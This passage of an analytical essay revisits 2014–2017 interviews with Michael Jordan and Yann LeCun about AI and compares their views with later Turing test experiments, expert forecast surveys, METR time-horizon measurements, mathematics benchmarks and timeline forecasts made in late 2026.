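As Jordan had predicted, enthusiasm for the big data label faded at about that time. The research firm Gartner dropped big data from its yearly chart of emerging technologies in 2015. Cloudera and Hortonworks, two of the best-known companies selling the software behind the boom, merged in early 2019, and a third, MapR, sold its business to Hewlett Packard Enterprise that summer. But Jordan was wrong about the consequences for the field, because the money he had expected to dry up kept coming. Snowflake, which stores and analyses companies' data, raised more than 3 billion dollars when it went public in 2020, and much of the enthusiasm moved to machine learning.

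### The Turing test

In the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and must decide which is which. Gomes asked whether a machine would pass in Jordan's lifetime. Jordan gave no date. He expected abilities to accumulate slowly, with no single moment when a new intelligence arrived, and thought that passing the test would be "a media event, but something that's not really important". He agreed when Gomes remarked that systems like Google's would never be confused with a human being.

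Machines have since passed several versions of the Turing test. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, had each judge chat with a person and a machine on a split screen. If the machine is indistinguishable from a person, judges should pick it as the human half the time. Some models received a "persona" prompt instructing them to play an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, served as a check that the judges were paying attention.

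Two other teams removed the time limit. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, put students and staff in separate rooms at a New Zealand university. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran their games online in Finnish, expecting the model to do worse in a language with less training data.

| Experiment | Machine | Time limit | Games | Judge took the machine for the human |
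|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen | GPT-4.5, persona | 5 minutes | 254 | 73% |
| Jones and Bergen | LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 5 minutes | 247 | 56% |
| Jones and Bergen | GPT-4.5, no persona | 5 minutes | 141 | 36% |
| Jones and Bergen | ELIZA | 5 minutes | 133 | 23% |
| Jones and Bergen | GPT-5, persona | 15 minutes | 150 | 59% |
| Temtsin and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | None | 37 | 3% |
| Segersven and Henttonen | ChatGPT 5.2 | None | 36 | 44% (8% undecided) |

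Temtsin and colleagues suspected that machines had passed earlier tests because the games were short. Their own data barely support this, since longer games did not make their judges significantly more accurate, and the Finnish games ran for 30 to 100 minutes. Their model was also older, and their prompt told it to "answer in formal language", nearly the opposite of the slang that worked in California. The Finnish sample is too small to rule out a modest advantage for the judges, and the Finnish researchers matched the length of the machine's answers to the human's, which may have helped the machine. Still, the Finnish judges were right 17 times and wrong 16 times, far less accurate than Temtsin's judges, who were right 36 times out of 37.

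Researchers also disputed whether the models or the people prompting them deserved the credit. Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that models could appear human but were perhaps less able to work out what that would take, because they needed people to write the persona for them. In Finland, Segersven and Henttonen had the model write its own persona. They described the experiment to it, asked for a suitable prompt, and added only the instruction about length.

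The experiments support Jordan's low opinion of the test as a marker of intelligence. In Jones and Bergen's first study, judges mostly made small talk and asked about knowledge and reasoning in only 12 percent of games. Judges in Finland took colloquial spelling and grammar as a sign of a human author in 23 assessments, and were right in two. Temtsin and colleagues still think the test will remain central for years, but if a machine can pass by writing casually, passing is weak evidence that it can do a person's intellectual work. The results do show how fast a limit can disappear, since in 2014 neither Gomes nor Jordan thought anybody would mistake a computer for a person, and about a decade later judges picked the computer as the human more often than the real person.

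### What the witnesses said about dates

Neither interview gives a date for human-level machines. Asked about the Singularity, Jordan said it was not an academic discipline and produced no algorithmic ideas that he could see. That is a fair reason for an engineer to ignore the subject, but a prediction that is no use to engineers can still come true. In Carr's extracts, LeCun said that Kurzweil sold a lot of books but, as far as he could tell, had contributed nothing to the science of AI. This criticizes Kurzweil more than his prediction. The closest LeCun came to a date was answering "Not anytime soon" when Gomes supposed that he did not expect people to be downloading their consciousness into computers in 30 years.

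Far more people have answered surveys on the question. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked several groups of AI experts when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median answers were 2022 for a 10% chance and 2040 for a 50% chance. Katja Grace and colleagues later used a stricter definition, asking researchers who had published at leading AI conferences when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by about 2060 in 2022 and by 2047 in 2023.

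When Gomes was writing, the typical surveyed expert also thought human-level machines were decades away, so the researchers he chose were no more pessimistic than the field on that point. But the surveys also give reason to distrust the field's dates. The estimate moved by 13 years in a single year, around the time that ChatGPT became popular. In the same 2023 survey, researchers who were asked a nearly identical question, when machines could fully take over every human occupation, gave 2116 as the date by which there was an even chance. In 2016, respondents expected AI to write good high-school essays by about 2026, but chatbots were doing so by early 2023. Their forecast for translation, which they expected by 2024, was better.

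Researchers seem to judge present limits much better than the pace of progress, because they can test present limits. Jordan could show a vision system a picture and see what it missed, but nobody could check a claim about 2040. Most of the testimony Gomes collected is about what machines could not do that year, which researchers could judge reliably, but his conclusion about timing depends on their less reliable judgments of pace.

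His choice of interviewees mattered there too. He approached Jordan as a known critic of hype, and reminded LeCun during the interview that LeCun had already rejected many of the Singularity movement's ideas. Other researchers with good credentials disagreed. Shane Legg, a cofounder of DeepMind, had published a forecast in 2011 with a mean date of 2028 for human-level AI. Legg would probably have acknowledged most of the same shortcomings in the machines of 2014 and still given Gomes a date only fourteen years away.

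## From present limits to a distant goal: the inference and progress since 2015

Gomes's articles also contain some material on the pace of progress. Nearly all of it comes from LeCun, who distrusted exponential forecasts and thought deep learning still lacked something basic.

### Curves that look exponential

In 2015, Gomes asked LeCun why the Singularity was so popular in Silicon Valley. In the extracts in *Brains, real and metaphorical*, LeCun borrowed a remark from Neil Gershenfeld of MIT that the first part of a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, looks a lot like an exponential. Progress that seems exponential is therefore "very likely to hit some limit", LeCun said, whether physical, economic or societal. He had made the same argument in KDnuggets' *Part 2 of the Interview with Yann LeCun* (2014), where he said that the difference between the curves is friction, and that futurists seemed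 to assume there would be none.

The mathematics is short. Something that grows exponentially grows in proportion to its present size, y. A sigmoid follows the same rule with a friction term that depends on a ceiling, C:

exponential: growth rate = ky

sigmoid: growth rate = ky(1 − y/C)

While y is small compared with C, the term in brackets is close to 1 and the two curves nearly coincide. If both start at 1 and the sigmoid's ceiling is 1,000, their values after time t are

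exponential: y = e^(kt)

sigmoid: y = 1,000 / (1 + 999e^(−kt))

| kt | Exponential | Sigmoid with ceiling 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20.1 | 19.7 |
| 5 | 148 | 129 |
| 7 | 1,097 | 523 |

At kt = 3 the curves differ by about 2 percent. Raising the ceiling to 10,000 moves the sigmoid's value at that point from 19.7 to a little over 20.0. An observer therefore can't tell from early measurements whether the ceiling is 1,000, 10,000 or absent, unless the measurements are extremely precise. The difference is obvious by kt = 7, but the sigmoid has passed half its ceiling by then.

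This is an equally good objection to Kurzweil's extrapolations and to any inference from the same early data that the ceiling is close. LeCun was surely right that growth eventually meets limits, but a sigmoid can level off far above human ability.

He also pointed out that the Singularity requires more than exponential growth, because it assumes that growth becomes infinite at a finite date. That would happen if each doubling took half as long as the one before, since an endless series of doublings would then fit into a fixed period (1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2). Ordinary exponential growth stays finite at every date, so evidence of steady doubling is not yet evidence for the Singularity in LeCun's sense.

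### What LeCun thought was missing

LeCun's other reason for caution was that deep learning in 2015 mostly meant supervised learning, in which people label the examples, often millions of them. Babies work out just by watching, without being told, that an object still exists when it goes behind another one. LeCun called this unsupervised learning and told Gomes that the brain was much better at it than any machine, so artificial systems must be missing "some very basic principles of biological learning".

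He expected the gap to close at some point. He said researchers already had unsupervised methods that worked, but a company could beat them by collecting more labelled data, so industry had no reason to use them yet.

In his 2017 article for IEEE Spectrum, Gomes granted that deep learning was clearly superior at matching pictures and translating languages, but wrote that many experts still questioned how much of an advance it would prove to be. He cited LeCun's comparison to driving in fog in support. But a driver in fog can't tell whether the road ahead is open or blocked by a brick wall, so the comparison is also consistent with continued progress.

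### From predicting words to doing tasks

The next large advance came from unsupervised learning, though in a form that LeCun had not expected. Developers give a network a passage of text and have it assign a probability to every word that could come next. (Strictly, it predicts fragments of words.) Training then adjusts the weights to make the actual next word more probable. If p is the probability that the network gave to that word, the usual penalty is

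penalty = −ln p

so a network that gave the right word a 25 percent chance incurs a penalty of 1.39, and one that gave it 50 percent incurs 0.69. The text itself contains the right answers, so nobody has to label anything. Researchers now call this self-supervised learning.

LeCun had spent at least ten years trying something similar with video. He hoped that a system trained to predict what happens next would learn that the world is three-dimensional and that objects move independently. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation with a Google executive, he said he was surprised that such a simple kind of prediction "works so well for text". Video turned out to be much harder because a network can spread its probabilities over a finite list of words, but no one knows how to do that for every possible next frame.

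The other ingredient was a new network design, the transformer. *Attention Is All You Need*, released by a team mostly at Google, introduced it in June 2017, the month of Gomes's article on chips. A transformer compares the words of a passage with each other and weighs which of them matter for interpreting each one. By the end of 2018, OpenAI and Google had both trained transformers on large amounts of unlabelled text and then adapted them to particular tasks with much less labelled data.

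Developers then made the models much larger. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights in 2019, and GPT-3 had 175 billion a year later. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2020 that the average penalty fell smoothly as models grew, roughly in proportion to

(number of weights)^(−0.076)

provided that data and computing power were not in short supply. Ten times as many weights therefore cut the penalty by about 16 percent. That looks like a poor return, but GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and write passable prose after seeing a few examples in its instructions, without any further training.

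A model that predicts text well may still answer questions badly, since plenty of text on the internet is wrong or unhelpful. Developers first dealt with this by having people rate the model's answers and adjusting the weights to favour the better ones. For mathematics and programming, they found a cheaper method, called reinforcement learning on checkable problems. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program checks which are correct, and training makes the successful lines of reasoning more likely. From 2024, this method produced models that work through a problem at length before answering.

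An agent runs such a model in a loop. The model writes a command, software carries it out and returns the result, and the model uses that result to write its next command. It can therefore run its own code, read the error message and try again, for hours if necessary.

Gomes's conclusion needed the premise that problems requiring a new idea usually take a long time to solve, and this history weakens it. LeCun named a missing principle in 2015, and a practical version of it was working on text about three years later. One case cannot establish how long such gaps usually last, and LeCun still thinks other ideas are missing. But even LeCun, who was one of the best-informed people in the field and had diagnosed the gap correctly, did not foresee where the solution would come from.

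### Measured progress by late 2026

The best-known measure of what agents can do comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR gives a model a set of tasks, mostly in software, and rates each one by how long it takes a skilled person. It then fits a curve that can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for the task, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon. When t equals h, the chance is one half. So a horizon of two hours means that the model completes about half of the tasks that take a person two hours. The model's own working time doesn't enter into it.

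From 2019 to 2025, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months, according to METR (2026). In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The best public model had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and the best models now reach as much as 27 hours on a new and harder set of checkable tasks. At the older pace, a one-hour horizon would have grown to about seven hours over the same period.

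The exact figures are uncertain. As of January 2026, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for models, so extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. That makes some of the early growth less impressive, but not the growth since March 2025, which took place among longer tasks, where difficulty does rise with length.

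A slowdown would be hard to spot in such data. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, describes a recent estimate in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In the worked example, the exponential is only about twice the sigmoid at kt = 7, so a single measurement this imprecise could not distinguish them even after the sigmoid had passed its halfway point. A series of measurements distinguishes them better, and so far the doubling time has shortened, whereas a nearby ceiling would lengthen it.

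Cotra's forecasts show how hard it is to judge the pace up close. In January 2026 her median guess for the end of the year was 24 hours. By early March she thought her forecasts for software were much too conservative. November's figure of 27 hours is still close to her January guess, although METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

Progress in mathematics has been even faster. Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI, consists of research-level problems whose answers a program can check. The best model solved about 5 percent of them when the tier launched in July 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Two months later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis,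 a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

Gomes defined generalized intelligence by reasoning and language, the areas where machines have advanced most since 2017. Deep learning may yet hit LeCun's brick wall, but by the end of 2026 it had not done so in either reasoning or language.

### The gap between demonstration and capability, again

Gomes would have asked what these results leave out. Half of the answer is in METR's definition, since a model at its horizon fails as often as it succeeds. Anyone who wants 80 percent reliability must give it shorter tasks. Setting the chance in METR's curve to 0.8 gives

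t = h × (¼)^(1/b)

and if b is 1, to take a simple value, a 27-hour horizon shrinks to a little under 7 hours.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its tasks are self-contained and well specified, to be fair to both people and machines. Most real work depends on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge or familiarity with a body of code. METR therefore compares a two-hour task with what a new hire could do in two hours, and an experienced colleague might need far less time. The test is honest, but METR removes part of the difficulty beforehand, much as Google did by mapping roads.

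Even the best models are inconsistent on very easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), the test mentioned earlier in connection with machine vision, has 544 questions that most people can answer, in families of four close variants. One question shows a photograph of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models were right on 96 to 98 percent of single tries, and given several attempts, they could solve every family. But their average fell to 85.8 percent when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and across the variants.

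Small error rates add up. A model that is right 97 percent of the time on each of four independent questions gets all four right only 89 percent of the time. The test probably exaggerates how often models make mistakes in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues started only from questions that had already defeated at least one model. Its finding about consistency still matters to anyone who wants to leave a machine unsupervised, since a long job gives the machine many chances to err.

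The gap is wider in work that can't be graded automatically. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is likely because reinforcement learning needs quick, clear feedback on each attempt, and nobody can quickly check whether a new research direction was a good choice. Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's tasks, and none met its standard for employees, according to Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). Two of the six ranked highest on Epoch's index of general capability.

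OpenAI's accounts of its own research show the same unevenness. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Two months later the company published success rates, which Udinmwen reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). Without help, OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They handled 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed about three quarters of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. These rates can be consistent with the earlier announcement, which described what the agents can do rather than how often they succeed.

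Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used internal figures of this kind to argue against forecasts of imminent superintelligence. Naam calculated that, at 80 percent success, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison probably overstates the shortfall because, as Naam discusses, real workloads include requests that are badly specified or impossible. If more than a fifth of tasks were impossible, no worker could reach 80 percent. A smaller factor would still leave a large gap. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October, which is harder to explain by impossible tasks unless they had become more common.

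The gap Gomes wrote about persists, but it now lies in different abilities. In 2014 Jordan doubted that a machine could cope with a cluttered photograph or the word "not". In 2026 people question whether a machine that can do several hours of skilled work will do it reliably, and whether it has the judgment to choose the work.

### Forecasts at the end of 2026

The shortest prominent forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, known for its 2025 scenario AI 2027. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Before this update, the member with the earliest forecast had given even odds of its arriving before 2029. They also give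 a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

Besides extending a curve, they think AI is already speeding up the research that improves AI, which would raise the growth rate k in the worked example as well as the level y. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising, and that perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration came from AI. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was multiplying the pace by about 1.7. The shorter doubling time for METR's horizons fits this account, but heavier spending on computers and staff could also have shortened it.

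Outsiders cannot properly check the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it. Gomes's method of questioning the builders works less well when they redact key evidence.

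Ege Erdil, another AI researcher, expects progress to take longer. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil put the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20 percent. His median date for full automation was 2040. His forecasts and the AI Futures Project's partly concern different events, because a machine could replace AI researchers well before machines could do every job. But they also conflict directly, since Erdil thinks an intelligence explosion before 2029 is unlikely and the AI Futures Project regards something close to it as the default. Even Erdil's 2040 date is only 23 years after Gomes's last article on the subject.

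LeCun remains the most prominent critic of the idea that language models will get there by themselves. He told Manyika there was "no question in my mind" that machines will one day match people in every domain. But he thinks the field needs "a few conceptual breakthroughs" first, and he objects to language models on three grounds:

- They try to predict every detail of their data. That is manageable for words, but much of what happens in the physical world is unpredictable, and a good model should ignore it, as a physicist predicts the pressure of a gas without tracking each molecule.
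- They lack a world model, meaning a way to predict what state the world will be in after a given action. A system with one could plan by working out which actions lead to its goal.
- Their developers have to train them on an endless variety of questions. A system that seems brilliant can give a nonsensical answer to a version of a question that its training did not cover.

The results in mathematics are a problem for the last of these objections. Nobody could have trained a model on a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because none existed. LeCun could answer that systems that generate many attempts and select the best are "no longer pure LLMs" because they add search, though he calls that kind of search very primitive. This answer may defend his claim about pure language models, but it makes the claim less useful for forecasting, because developers can add whatever works.

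His point about the physical world has better support. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. This is roughly what we would expect if LeCun is right. He also has a stake in the argument as executive chairman of AMI Labs, a company developing the alternative he recommends: systems that learn a simplified representation of the world and make predictions within it.

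LeCun gave no date for the breakthroughs he is waiting for, just as he left the timing open when he told Gomes about the fog. He has said that it will take the wider scientific community to find them, and that ten people working in secret will not do it within a few years.
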